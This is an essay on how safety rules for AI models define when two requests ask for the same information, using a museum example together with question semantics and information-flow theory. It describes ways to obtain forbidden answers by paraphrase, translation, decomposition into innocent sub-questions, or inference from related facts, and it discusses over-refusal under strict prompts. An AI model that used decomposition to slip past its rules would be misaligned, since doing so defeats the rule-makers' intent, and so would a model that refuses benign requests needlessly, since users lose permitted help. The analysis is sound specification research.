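# When two requests ask for the same information: definitions of sameness in safety rules

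## Why a rule about information needs a definition of sameness

A safety specification is a set of written rules for what an AI model or an online platform may and may not provide. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write such rules about weapons, crime, private data and other subjects, and train their models to follow them. Many of these rules concern information. Each of those has a forbidden question, whose answer the model should withhold. People can seek that answer in many ways, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which of those ways count as asking for the same thing. This problem existed before chatbots. Linguists face it when they study what two questions have in common, security engineers when they study what a program leaks about a secret, and courts when they order a platform to remove a post and its equivalents.

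### Rules and their examples

OpenAI sorts safety-related requests into categories, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own specification dividing safe outputs from unsafe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how these specifications are used in training. First, a model writes sample answers with the specification in its prompt, and OpenAI trains on those answers with the specification removed. Then a second model scores new answers between 0 and 1 for compliance, and the training procedure multiplies that score by one for helpfulness, so an answer that plainly breaks the rule gets a combined score of zero however helpful it is. Training therefore carries a mistake about what the rule covers into the model's behaviour.

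Specifications vary in length. *PL-Guard* (2026), which checks requests with probabilistic logic, includes a minimal policy of three sentences. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses four parts (objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines) and leaves out much of OpenAI's longer guidance, partly because a long text may hurt the reasoning of weaker models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long public document, pairs its principles with a few short sample conversations, some marked as compliant and some as violations. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it prefers a small number of informative examples near a decision boundary. It compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill it out.

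Most requests come under a specification because they resemble something in it, but an example alone does not settle which resemblances count. Suppose a museum director's only instruction to the information desk is not to answer "Which room holds the painting?" Taken literally, the instruction covers only that exact wording. A clerk who wants to obey it has to extend it to other requests, and could do so in several ways. The director may have meant all questions about that painting, all questions about where works hang, or anything that would let a visitor find the painting tonight.

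OpenAI has a clause that treats disallowed content "in disguised form", including content in another language, as the same as the content given directly. (The company revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but none of the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concerns the clause.) This definition of sameness covers translation, but it is a short list of examples ending in "etc.", all of them changes in the form of the content. It is unclear whether the clause also covers three innocent questions whose answers add up to the forbidden one. For such gaps, OpenAI has a general instruction to respect the letter and the spirit of a rule, but readers must already know the spirit to apply it.

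Readers can interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model following the rule "minimize harm" may count only physical harm or may also count emotional and reputational harm, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably. The researchers had a panel of interpreters judge 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The panel grew more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, and also when they prescribed a way of reading them. Consistency is a modest gain, since a panel can agree on a reading that is far too narrow, but without it nobody can tell what the rule requires. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model acting as a judge,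 could not determine whether certain responses complied with OpenAI's specification, because the text didn't say whether a disclaimer makes a response to a sensitive request safe enough.

### Six requests at a museum desk

The museum has eight rooms, numbered 1 to 8. It has two floors and two wings, and each room faces either the street or the courtyard, with one room for every combination. The painting hangs in one of the eight, and the desk must not disclose which room holds it tonight. In other respects the clerk should help visitors as usual. Six requests arrive:

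- (a) "Which room holds the painting?"
- (b) The same question in another language.
- (c) "Which seven rooms do not hold it?"
- (d) Three questions in turn: which floor is it on, which wing, and which side?
- (e) "Which room is kept at 45% humidity?", from someone who knows that only the painting's room is.
- (f) "Is it in room 5?"

Anyone would recognize the question in another language as the same request. The request for the seven empty rooms sounds different, and a full answer to it doesn't include the room with the painting. Yet most people will call it the same request after a moment's thought, because only one room is missing from the list.

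The three questions about floor, wing and side are harder to judge by intuition. Each answer halves the number of rooms left, from eight to four to two to one. Together the answers reveal where the painting is, but no single one does, and a visitor might ask about the floor only to decide whether to take the lift. Should the clerk refuse the first question, the last, or all three?

The humidity question is harder to recognize as dangerous because it does not mention the painting. A heating engineer could ask it during ordinary work and learn nothing about art. It becomes dangerous when combined with something the visitor already knows, and the clerk may not know that the visitor knows it.

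Answering "Is it in room 5?" reveals the location if the answer is yes, but rules out only one of the eight rooms if the answer is no. The clerk cannot protect the location by truthfully answering "no" and refusing only when the answer is "yes", because a visitor who understands the policy will read the refusal as a yes.

Examples like these vary a request in four ways. A paraphrase is the same question in different words of the same language ("Where is the painting hanging tonight?"). A translation is the same question in another language. Decomposition splits the request into several whose answers together give the same information, as with floor, wing and side. Inference from related facts uses background knowledge to derive the forbidden answer from a fact about something else, as with the humidity.

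A jailbreak is an input written to make a model provide what its rules forbid. The four variations are not jailbreaks in themselves. A tourist who asks in Portuguese usually does so because that is the language they speak, and a definition of sameness has to work for them too.

### Wording, question, answer, intent and effect

Much of the disagreement about whether two requests are "the same" comes from confusing five things: the words of the request, the question they express, the answer, the asker's purpose, and what the answer enables the asker to do.

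A request's wording is its string of words. Its question is what someone would have to tell the asker to settle the matter. In the formal study of questions, a question corresponds to a division of the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. One question can have many wordings, as the museum's first two requests show. One wording can also express two questions, even when one is permitted and the other forbidden. In a sample conversation in the *Model Spec*, a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, and the model gives the office number. The user then explains that the request was for the mayor's personal cell phone number, and the model declines.

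A rule meant to depend on what information is requested can end up depending on how the request is worded. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which sorts the safety policies that models state for themselves, has classes for absolute rules, conditional rules and "framing-sensitive" rules, under which the response changes with the phrasing of the request. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts to OpenAI's o3 that "ask for the exact same information". The model answered one in full and refused the other, whose phrasing pointed more openly towards harm. They attribute this to refusal training, which taught the model to judge the purpose implied in the prompt.

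OpenAI's remedy, called safe-completion, was to penalise unsafe content in the answer, whatever the prompt looked like. OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the comparison is fairly informative because the models were otherwise the same.

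Two questions can also have the same answer without asking for the same information. Suppose room 5 holds the painting and is also closed for cleaning. Then "room 5" correctly answers both "Which room holds the painting?" and "Which room is closed for cleaning?", but a visitor who asks about the cleaning learns nothing about the painting unless the two facts are connected. Differently worded answers can also identify the same room, as when one visitor is told "room 5" and another is given its floor, wing and side, with no word in common.

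Intent is the purpose for which a person makes a request. A courier with a new frame, an admirer and a thief may all ask where the painting is, in identical words, and the correct answer is the same for all of them. Knowing the purpose helps in judging risk. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) introduces a dataset in which human annotators recorded what each user was trying to achieve, and safety classifiers improved when they learned to predict it. But many of the requests were inherently ambiguous. The annotators graded harm on a four-point scale to capture their uncertainty, and the later experiments reduced that scale to two labels, safe and harmful. Even a clerk who knew each person's purpose, and could therefore tell the thief from the courier, would still have to decide whether the thief's question about humidity is a question about the painting.

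Requests can also be compared by what their answers enable. A visitor who says "Please take me to the painting" hasn't asked for the room number, but a clerk who agrees gives away everything the rule was meant to protect. The same room number is of little use to somebody who cannot enter the building. OpenAI has moved some of its rules toward judging what a response enables. According to Yuan and colleagues, its policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether a request sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions, but now depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The revised policy still gives some weight to purpose, since a user who states a clear intent to do harm should get a refusal even where the policy allows that kind of information. A single specification can rely on the answer, its effect and the asker's intent at once, and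 two requests that match on one of these may differ on another.

### Too narrow and too wide

A definition of sameness can be too narrow or too wide. If it is too narrow, reworded requests get through. A museum rule that matches the English sentence word for word would stop the first visitor and let all the others pass. A definition that is too wide blocks harmless questions. A rule against any question that touches on the painting or the rooms would stop all six visitors, including the one who wants to know when the artist lived and the one looking for the toilets. The three-sentence policy in *PL-Guard* guards against both errors. One sentence tells the model to refuse requests for harmful instructions, and another tells it not to refuse benign requests "merely because they mention sensitive or dangerous topics". *AdaGuard* (2026) also covers both errors in its marking scheme for models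 that check text against a policy. The most heavily weighted item under policy understanding is whether the model states what the policy covers, "no more, no less".

Rules about form are appealing because a computer can check them exactly. *Position* (2024), a conference paper on the limits of censoring model outputs, argues that checking outputs for forbidden meaning can be seen as an undecidable problem, which means that no procedure gives the right verdict in every case. It proposes restrictions on form as a first step towards guarantees. It also notes that people can rebuild a forbidden output from permitted ones, so checking outputs one at a time is not enough, and it calls for new definitions. The undecidability claim rules out a perfect checker for everything a model might write. It does not apply to a clerk with only eight rooms to consider, who still has to decide about the humidity.

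Rule-makers sometimes knowingly accept one of the errors. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but to help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, although a thief could use the second answer too. The company concedes that this is not ideal, but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. It relies on its usage policies to deal with the remaining misuse, and can act against a user's account under them.

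Making a model stricter does not remove the choice between the errors. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrow a pair of measures from signal detection theory that shows why. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. Let z be the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

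d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures how reluctant it is to refuse any request, with lower values meaning it refuses more readily. Suppose one clerk refuses 90% of forbidden questions and 20% of harmless ones, and a stricter clerk refuses 97% and 40%. Both have a d′ of about 2.1, so the stricter clerk is no better at recognising forbidden questions. The stricter clerk answers fewer of them by refusing more questions of both kinds, and so has a c of −0.8, compared with −0.2 for the first clerk.

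Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in c, which measures readiness to refuse, but only 8% of that in d′, which measures discrimination. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Prompts that stated concrete conditions for refusal also made models more likely to refuse, without reliably improving their discrimination. The evidence on the three most advanced models is thin because they were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The prompts also set general priorities, such as avoiding physical harm, without defining what counts as asking for a particular piece of information, so the result is a warning about stern wording more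 than about careful definitions.

Both measures also require someone to have already sorted the requests into safe and unsafe. When the clerk refuses to say whether the painting is in room 5, H rises if that question is classed with the forbidden one, and FA rises if it is not. Statistics can't determine how to class it, so the museum must first define what counts as asking where the painting is.

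## Questions as divisions of the possibilities

The most exact definition of "the same question" comes from the philosophers Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, who developed it in Amsterdam in the 1980s. Their handbook chapter *Questions* distinguishes three things that people call a question: the interrogative sentence, the act of asking, and the sentence's content. Their theory is about the content. It starts from three principles that the philosopher Charles Hamblin published in 1958. First, an answer is a statement, even when it is a single word such as "upstairs". Second, the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Third, anyone who knows what would count as an answer knows what the question means.

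On these principles, a question is a partition, or division, of the possible situations. Two situations belong to the same group when the question has the same true answer in both. "Which room holds the painting?" divides the situations into eight groups, and a visitor can understand the question without knowing which group tonight's situation belongs to. "Has the same answer as" is an equivalence relation, which means that every situation matches itself, that if A matches B, then B matches A, and that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

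Write Q(w) for the complete true answer to question Q in situation w. Two questions Q and R are the same when, for every pair of situations w and v,

Q(w) = Q(v) exactly when R(w) = R(v)

The definition does not mention wording. When the visitor asks which seven rooms do not hold the painting, the true answer is a different list for each of the eight possible locations. If the painting hangs in room 5, for example, the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8. This request therefore makes the same eight groups as the direct question.

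"Is it in room 5?" and "Is it somewhere other than room 5?" are also the same question, since both separate room 5 from the other seven. But a bare "yes" identifies the room if it answers the first wording, and only rules out room 5 if it answers the second. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, makes the same observation about "Are you married?" and "Are you unmarried?" Anyone checking replies against a rule therefore needs to see the questions too.

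### Entailment and the combined question

One question entails another when every complete answer to it also settles the other. In the notation above, Q entails R when, for every w and v,

if Q(w) = Q(v), then R(w) = R(v)

When question Q entails question R, each group that Q makes lies wholly inside one of R's groups. "Which room holds the painting?" entails "Which floor is it on?" because each room is on one floor. The second question does not entail the first, because knowing the floor still leaves four possible rooms. Two questions are the same when each entails the other.

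One statement can entail another even when the corresponding yes-or-no questions do not. "It is upstairs in the east wing" entails "It is upstairs", but the question "Is it upstairs in the east wing?" does not entail "Is it upstairs?", because the answer "no" leaves open whether it is upstairs. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that, given two different yes-or-no questions, neither entails the other unless one of them has the same answer in every situation.

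Suppose the painting is sometimes out on loan, and the desk must not confirm whether it is in the building. A "yes" to "Is it in room 5?" would settle that question, but a "no" would leave it open, so the request does not entail it. A rule that covered only requests that entail the forbidden question would allow this one.

Several questions together make a combined question, which puts two situations in the same group only when every one of the questions has the same answer in both. Its groups are the overlaps between the groups of the separate questions. At the museum, floor, wing and side each split the eight rooms into two groups of four. Combining floor and wing gives four groups of two, and adding side gives eight groups of one. The direct question divides the rooms in the same way, so the three innocent questions together are exactly the forbidden question. Each one alone is only a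 question that the forbidden one entails. Under this definition, the set is therefore forbidden, but the definition doesn't determine which of the three questions the clerk should refuse.

### The same structure in computer security

Researchers in computer security reached this structure while trying to describe what a program reveals about a secret. A deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, partitions the possible secrets into groups according to the output each one produces. In 1993 Jaisook Landauer and Timothy Redmond called the collection of all such partitions the "lattice of information". Morgan's *A nondeterministic lattice of information* explains that the program does not let an attacker tell apart secrets in the same group. This is Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory with "secret" in place of "situation" and "output" in place of "answer".

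Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described such a lattice in a little-read note of 1953. According to *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2023), he was dissatisfied with his own measure of information because two unrelated sources can produce information at the same rate without producing the same information. He proposed treating a piece of information as the set of all its encodings that can be converted into one another without loss. A program that prints 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones gives the same information as a program that prints "Even" and "Odd". For the same reason, a faithful translation of the clerk's answer gives the same information as the original.

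In the lattice, one partition stands above another when it splits the other's groups further or leaves them as they are. The top partition gives every secret its own group, and the bottom one puts all secrets in a single group, so the output reveals nothing. Hunt and colleagues illustrate this order with the colours red, orange, green and blue. One function reports whether a colour is primary, which separates red and blue from orange and green. Another reports whether it appears in a traffic light, which separates blue from the rest. Neither partition stands above the other. Combining them gives three groups (red alone, blue alone, and orange with green). A function that names the primary colours and lumps the others together produces the same groups.

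Any two elements of a lattice have a lowest element above both, which here is the combined question, and a highest element below both, which is the information they share. There are 15 ways to partition four colours and 4,140 ways to partition eight rooms. A request about the painting's location can be phrased in unlimited ways, but in this theory there are only 4,140 different questions about it, including the trivial one that everybody can already answer.

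Hunt and colleagues also give a practical test for the order. One function reveals at least as much as another if someone who has its output can compute the other's output without looking at the secret again. A visitor who knows the number of the painting's room can list the seven empty rooms, and a visitor who has that list can name the painting's room. A visitor who knows only the floor cannot work out the room.

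The lattice has two shortcomings that matter for the clerk. The first is that it treats running for ever like any other output, and Hunt and colleagues build a finer lattice to record the difference. They describe a program that returns 1 for an even number and runs for ever on an odd one. It sorts numbers into the same two groups as a program that reports both cases, but someone waiting for the result on an odd number never learns that none is coming. Similarly, a clerk who answers "no" when the painting is elsewhere, and says nothing when the guess is right, reveals the location only to visitors who can tell a final silence from a slow reply.

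The other difficulty is that Landauer and Redmond's model requires the same output every time, whereas a chatbot may answer the same request differently on different days. Morgan reports that researchers have extended the ordering to programs that involve probability, but that the result is only a partial order. It ranks some programs against others, but doesn't guarantee that every pair has a lowest element above both and a highest element below both.

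### How much a single answer gives away

Entailment is all or nothing, and a museum may also want to know how far a single answer moves a visitor towards the room. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*, divides the task in two: find the partition, then put a number on it. The usual number is Shannon's entropy. If the groups of a partition have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in an answer, counted in bits, is

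H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the painting is equally likely to be in any of the eight rooms, the full answer gives 3 bits and the floor alone gives 1.

The question "Is it in room 5?" divides the possibilities less evenly. A "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as much as the direct answer. A "no" has a probability of 7/8 and gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. By this measure the question reveals about half as much as the question about the floor, but the average doesn't show that in one case in eight the visitor learns the exact room.

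Another measure is the visitor's chance of finding the room with a single guess. Without any information, the chance is 1/8. After learning the floer, it is 1/4. After the answer about room 5, it is also 1/4, since the visitor is certain one time in eight and otherwise picks from seven rooms (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7). By this measure the two questions are equally dangerous, although the floor question carries nearly twice as many bits.

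Either answer can be more informative, depending on what the visitor already believes. Suppose rooms 1 to 4 are downstairs and rooms 5 to 8 are upstairs. A visitor who has narrowed the location to room 5 or room 6 can work it out from the answer about room 5, but learns nothing from the floor. If the visitor has instead narrowed it to room 1 or room 6, the floor settles the location and the answer about room 5 doesn't help.

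Malacaria proves that this can happen whenever neither partition refines the other. If one refines the other, the finer partition gives the visitor at least as good a chance of guessing the secret as the coarser one, whatever probabilities the visitor starts from and however many guesses are allowed. This is a strong reason to write rules in terms of entailment. A request that entails the forbidden question reveals at least as much as that question to every visitor, and the clerk can know this without estimating anyone's beliefs.

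The museum must also decide how to treat requests that fall short of entailment. Groenendijk and Stokhof count a statement as a partial answer if it excludes at least one possible answer. A rule against only complete answers would let the clerk narrow the eight rooms down to two, while a rule against all partial answers would stop the clerk from mentioning that room 3 is empty for repainting. The museum can set a limit between these extremes by measuring information in bits, but it has to choose how many bits to allow.

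### What the asker already knows

The humidity question needs a larger set of situations, because each one must now specify both the painting's room and the room at 45% humidity. If exactly one room is at 45%, there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. The question about the painting divides them into eight groups of eight, and the question about humidity divides them into eight different groups of eight. Neither question entails the other. A heating engineer who learns that room 5 is at 45% still has eight possible locations for the painting, and if all 64 combinations were equally likely beforehand, the answer gives 0 bits of information about where the painting hangs.

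If a visitor knows that the painting's room is the only one at 45% humidity, only eight of the 64 combinations remain possible, those with the painting in that room. Both questions divide those eight into the same groups, so they are equivalent for this visitor, and the answer about humidity gives the full 3 bits.

Groenendijk and Stokhof define entailment relative to a set of possible situations, which one can read as the situations a person's information leaves open. Entailment is logical when it holds for every such set. Some pairs of questions are therefore the same for everybody, and others only for people with certain background knowledge.

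Even the request for the seven empty rooms belongs with the second kind. In their example, knowing who will be at a party is the same as knowing who will not be there only if one knows which people are under discussion. Similarly, a visitor who is told which rooms lack the painting can name the remaining room only if they know which rooms exist. The phrase "which seven rooms" suggests that this visitor does know, but a stranger who asked for the rooms without the painting might not.

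Groenendijk and Stokhof also describe replies that create a new link between two questions, so that an answer to either also answers the other. For example, "It is in the same room as the harpsichord" gives no room number, so a newcomer could not find the painting from this reply alone. But the newcomer can now find the painting by asking where the harpsichord is, a question that was harmless before the reply.

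A rule therefore has to specify what knowledge it assumes. It cannot cover every question that is equivalent to the forbidden one for some possible visitor, because nearly every question is. For example, "Is the lift working?" is equivalent to "Which floor is it on?" for somebody who has heard that the staff stop the lift whenever the painting is upstairs. The museum could instead assume that visitors know what the floor plan shows, plus any specific facts that it has reason to think have leaked. The theory also assumes that people see everything that follows from what they know, so it treats two questions as the same even when it takes a long calculation to discover that they are equivalent.

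### When any one answer will do

So far every question has had exactly one complete true answer in each situation, but many ordinary requests have more than one. Groenendijk and Stokhof themselves raise the example "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" If the station kiosk and the bookshop both sell them, "at the kiosk" and "at the bookshop" are both true, and either one satisfies a tourist who asks. The answers do not exclude each other, so they do not form a partition.

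Linguists call this a mention-some question. In a mention-all question, such as "Which students passed the test?", the asker normally wants the full list. Ciardelli's other mention-some examples include "How can I get to the station from here?" and a request for an example of a continuous function. He proves that the partition theory covers a question only if, in every situation, there is a single true statement that all true and sufficient answers imply, and there is no such statement when two shops sell newspapers.

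Once the tourist knows that the kiosk sells Italian newspapers, he or she doesn't need to know whether the bookshop does too. The theory could treat the tourist's question as "Which places sell Italian newspapers?", which does have a partition. With two shops that may or may not stock them, it divides the possibilities into four groups. But "at the kiosk" is then only a partial answer, because it leaves open whether the bookshop also sells them.

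Approximate questions cause the same trouble. If 412 people visited the museum today, "412, give or take ten" and "415, give or take ten" are both true and precise enough for someone who wants the figure to within ten. Requests that offer a choice, such as "Tell me the floor or the wing", also cause this trouble. Floor and wing have no information in common in the lattice. The ground floor of the east wing matches the ground floor of the west wing (same floor), which matches the upper floor of the west wing (same wing), and continuing the chain puts the whole building in one group. Yet a visitor who hears either answer can rule out four rooms.

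The philosopher Nuel Belnap used the term "unique-answer fallacy" for the belief that every question has one complete answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof prefer to call it an assumption, and they allow that there may be several kinds of question, only one of which partitions describe. This is a fair defence of the theory as linguistics, but a rule-maker who relies on the theory still has to check that the forbidden question is of the kind that partitions describe.

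### Resolution conditions

Ciardelli's alternative belongs to a newer approach called inquisitive semantics. It identifies a question with its resolution conditions, meaning the information needed to settle it. An information state is the set of situations a person's information leaves open. The meaning of a question Q is the collection Res(Q) of all information states that settle it.

A state settles a question with a partition when all the situations still open lie in one group, so the older theory's account of these questions still holds. A state settles the newspaper question when some particular place sells Italian newspapers in every situation still open. The person need not know about any other place. Entailment becomes simpler to define. Q entails R when every state in Res(Q) is also in Res(R). A state settles "Q and R" when it settles both, and it settles "Q or R" when it settles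 at least one.

The test has to look at all the remaining situations at once. A smaller repair would still compare them two at a time and count two as matching if they share at least one good answer, but Ciardelli shows that this fails. His argument also applies to a museum roof terrace with three routes up (a lift, a staircase and a passage behind the café). Suppose a visitor knows that exactly two are open tonight, but not which two. That leaves three situations, and any two of them share an open route, so they all match when compared in pairs, as if the visitor already knew a way up. But no route is open in all three situations, so the visitor cannot name one that is certain to be open.

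Several earlier theories instead define a question by a list of its acceptable answers. Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen object, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions* (revised May 2026), that these theories give no clear criterion for what belongs on the list. Ciardelli adds that the same question can have two different lists. "Does Alice live in Canada or in the US?" and "Does Alice live in Canada, in the US, or in California?" have different lists, but the same information settles both. Safety rules that list forbidden answers have both problems, because the list does not settle whether an unlisted answer belongs on it, and a longer list may cover nothing new.

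A reply can also resolve a question without being a natural response to it. "Alice loves risotto, and her phone number is 06389203" is an odd response to a request for her number, but it resolves the question. Similarly, a clerk who mentions the room number in the middle of a long story about the frame has disclosed the location.

Whether a question asks for one answer or all of them often depends on more than its wording. *Wh-questions in dynamic inquisitive semantics* (Roelofsen and Dotlačil, 2023) derives both readings within a single framework, along with some of the constraints on when the one-answer, or "mention-some", reading is available. A rule about "where to buy" something should therefore state which reading it forbids.

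### Rules about how to do something

Many safety rules forbid instructions, and a person who wants instructions usually needs only one method that works. Under the partition theory, the complete answer to "How can I get to the terrace?" is the full list of open routes, so a clerk who reveals only the lift gives a partial answer. Under Ciardelli's definition, the same clerk has settled the question. If the museum wants to keep visitors from finding a way up, its rule has to forbid revealing any single route, including those the director did not think of, so it is safer for the rule to name the goal than to list the routes.

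The same definition makes some refusals unnecessary. A visitor asks, "How can I see the painting?" One true answer is to walk into room 5 tonight, which the clerk must not disclose. Another is to join tomorrow's ten o'clock tour. Since any one way answers the question, the clerk can recommend the tour and say nothing about tonight. If the clerk had to list every way, they would have to refuse or break the rule. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which judges the answer instead of the prompt, allows this kind of help. The clerk has no such choice when asked "Which room holds the painting?", because every true and complete answer discloses the location.

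Resolution conditions also cover requests that entailment between questions misses. "Is the lift to the terrace open?" and "How can I get to the terrace?" don't entail each other, since answering "no" to the first leaves open which other routes are available, and answering "by the staircase" to the second leaves open whether the lift is working. But a "yes" to the first resolves the second, because it gives the visitor a way up. A rule-maker can find such cases by checking whether any possible reply would leave the visitor knowing enough to settle the forbidden question.

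Ciardelli's account assumes that a question, together with its context, has definite resolution conditions. This assumption is the account's weakest point for how-to requests. "By the staircase" settles the question for a member of staff, but not for a stranger who cannot find the staircase. The word "how" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it can ask for a road, a method, a means or a process, among other things. "How do you perform an appendectomy?" asks for a method, and "How do DNA molecules replicate?" asks for a process. A rule against methods can allow explanations of processes, but a detailed enough explanation may contain a method.

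A false belief may also affect whether someone knows the answer to a question. The entry describes a case by the philosopher Benjamin George in which Janna and Rupert both know that a shop called Newstopia sells Italian newspapers, but Rupert also wrongly believes that a stationer called PaperWorld sells them. George argues that Janna knows where to buy an Italian newspaper and Rupert does not. Experiments by Jonathan Phillips and George support the view that false beliefs of this kind affect people's judgements about who knows. Yet Rupert can still get a newspaper, because if he tries PaperWorld first, he can then go to Newstopia.

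Similarly, the terrace visitor knows that two of the three routes are open but not which two, and so can find a way up within two attempts. This visitor counts as uninformed if the museum's rule is meant to protect knowledge of a particular route, but as sufficiently informed if it is meant to keep people off the roof.

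## Equivalent content that takes work to recognise

The partition theory and Ciardelli's resolution conditions both assume that people see everything that follows from what they know, but real people have to work things out. The number 10403 is the product of the primes 101 and 103, and of no other set of primes. A program that prints a number and a program that prints its prime factors therefore sort the possible numbers into the same groups, so in the lattice of information their outputs are the same information. Getting the number from its factors takes one multiplication, but someone working by hand to find the factors has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and succeeds only at the twenty-sixth prime. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method recovers them from the product in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

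Suppose the clerk says that the painting's room number is the last digit of the larger prime factor of 10403. According to the partition theory, the clerk has disclosed room 3, because the riddle and the plain answer are consistent with the same situations. That is reasonable for a riddle that a visitor can solve in ten minutes. But the theory would also count the room as disclosed if the clerk used a 600-digit product of two large primes, although no visitor could work out the room number from it.

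Encryption raises the same difficulty. An encrypted letter and the plain letter give the same information to someone who holds the key, since the key turns either into the other. But under the theory, many readers without the key also have the letter, because the theory sets no limit on the time spent decrypting it. When a key is much shorter than the letter, usually only one key produces sensible text, so a reader with unlimited time could try them all and recognise the right one.

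### Hyperintensionality and logical omniscience

Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates necessarily equivalent contents, which are true in exactly the same possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant with a 40% chance of succeeding, which is the same as a 60% chance of failing. People are more inclined to expect success when they hear the first wording, so their beliefs depend on more than the situations in which a statement is true. Mathematical truths are an extreme case. "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many primes" are true in every possible situation, so a theory that defines content by the situations in which a statement is true gives them the same content.

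The standard model of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962, has a related problem called logical omniscience. In this model, a person knows a statement when it holds in every situation compatible with what they know. Anything that follows from the statement also holds in those situations, so the person knows that too. By this reasoning, anyone who knew the basic laws of arithmetic in 1700 knew Fermat's Last Theorem, nearly three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it.

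Some philosophers keep the coarse theory and try to explain such cases within it. Robert Stalnaker, for example, holds that a person who doesn't know a necessary truth has failed to grasp what the sentence stating it expresses. This fits the reader without the key fairly well, since they don't know what the encrypted letter means, but it is much less convincing for the riddle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a mathematician can understand every word of a conjecture and still wonder whether it is true. Similarly, a visitor who understands "larger prime factor" still has to do the divisions.

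David Lewis proposed that a mind has separate compartments, so that someone can hold two beliefs without putting them together. A visitor who was told the floor on Monday and the wing on Tuesday might hold the two facts separately in this way. Often, though, people consider all the premises together and still struggle to see that a remote conclusion follows.

Timothy Williamson blames faulty rules of thumb for the intuition that equivalent statements differ in content. People accept "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" and reject "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze", although "furze" and "gorse" name the same plant. He concludes that such reactions are poor evidence about content, though critics dispute the psychology behind his argument. The museum doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the director cares about how soon a visitor reaches the painting,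 and the riddle and the plain answer differ in that even if they have the same content.

### Too coarse or too fine

An obvious repair is to distinguish contents more finely. The philosophers Bjerring and Schwarz, in *Granularity problems*, argue that every way of assigning contents to sentences is implausibly coarse, implausibly fine, or both. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some differently worded sentences have the same content, such as "I nearly fell" and "I almost fell", or "It is raining" and "Il pleut".
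2. Some necessarily equivalent sentences have different contents, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many primes".
3. A chain of sentences can lead from one content to a different one even though each sentence is trivially equivalent to the next.
4. If A has the same content as B, and B has the same content as C, then A has the same content as C.

There is a strong case that differently worded sentences can have the same content. When Euclid discovered that there are infinitely many primes, he did not make a second discovery that the number of primes is infinite. And if every difference in wording made a difference in content, an English report of what Euclid believed would attribute to him, though he spoke no English, a belief that only an English sentence could express.

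The number 10403 provides a short chain of the required kind:

n = 10403

n = 10404 − 1

n = 102² − 1

n = (102 − 1)(102 + 1)

n = 101 × 103

Someone who remembers school algebra will accept each line as a restatement of the one above it, but may not see at a glance that the last line restates the first. If all neighbouring lines have the same content, so do the first and last. If the first and last differ, the content must change between two neighbouring lines, and it is hard to justify any particular place. For example, if it changed after the tenth line of a longer chain, the first and tenth lines would have the same content and the tenth and eleventh would not, even though the tenth and eleventh are more obviously equivalent.

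Translation can produce the same problem. German has one word, "Waldmurmeltier", for the animal called a woodchuck or a whistle-pig in English, so "There are woodchucks" and "There are whistle-pigs" have the same German translation. If translation always preserves content, both English sentences have the same content as the German one, and therefore as each other, even in a conversation where someone knows one of them and has yet to learn the other.

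The logician Gottlob Frege proposed that two sentences have the same content when nobody could regard one as true and the other as false. As Bjerring and Schwarz point out, the result depends on whom "nobody" covers. An algebra teacher finds it obvious that x = ln y and y = eˣ have the same content, while a student may be unsure. The test may give the coarse contents of the partition theory if "nobody" covers only ideal reasoners, but if it includes utterly confused people, no two sentences have the same content. The test can avoid chains like the one above only at these extremes.

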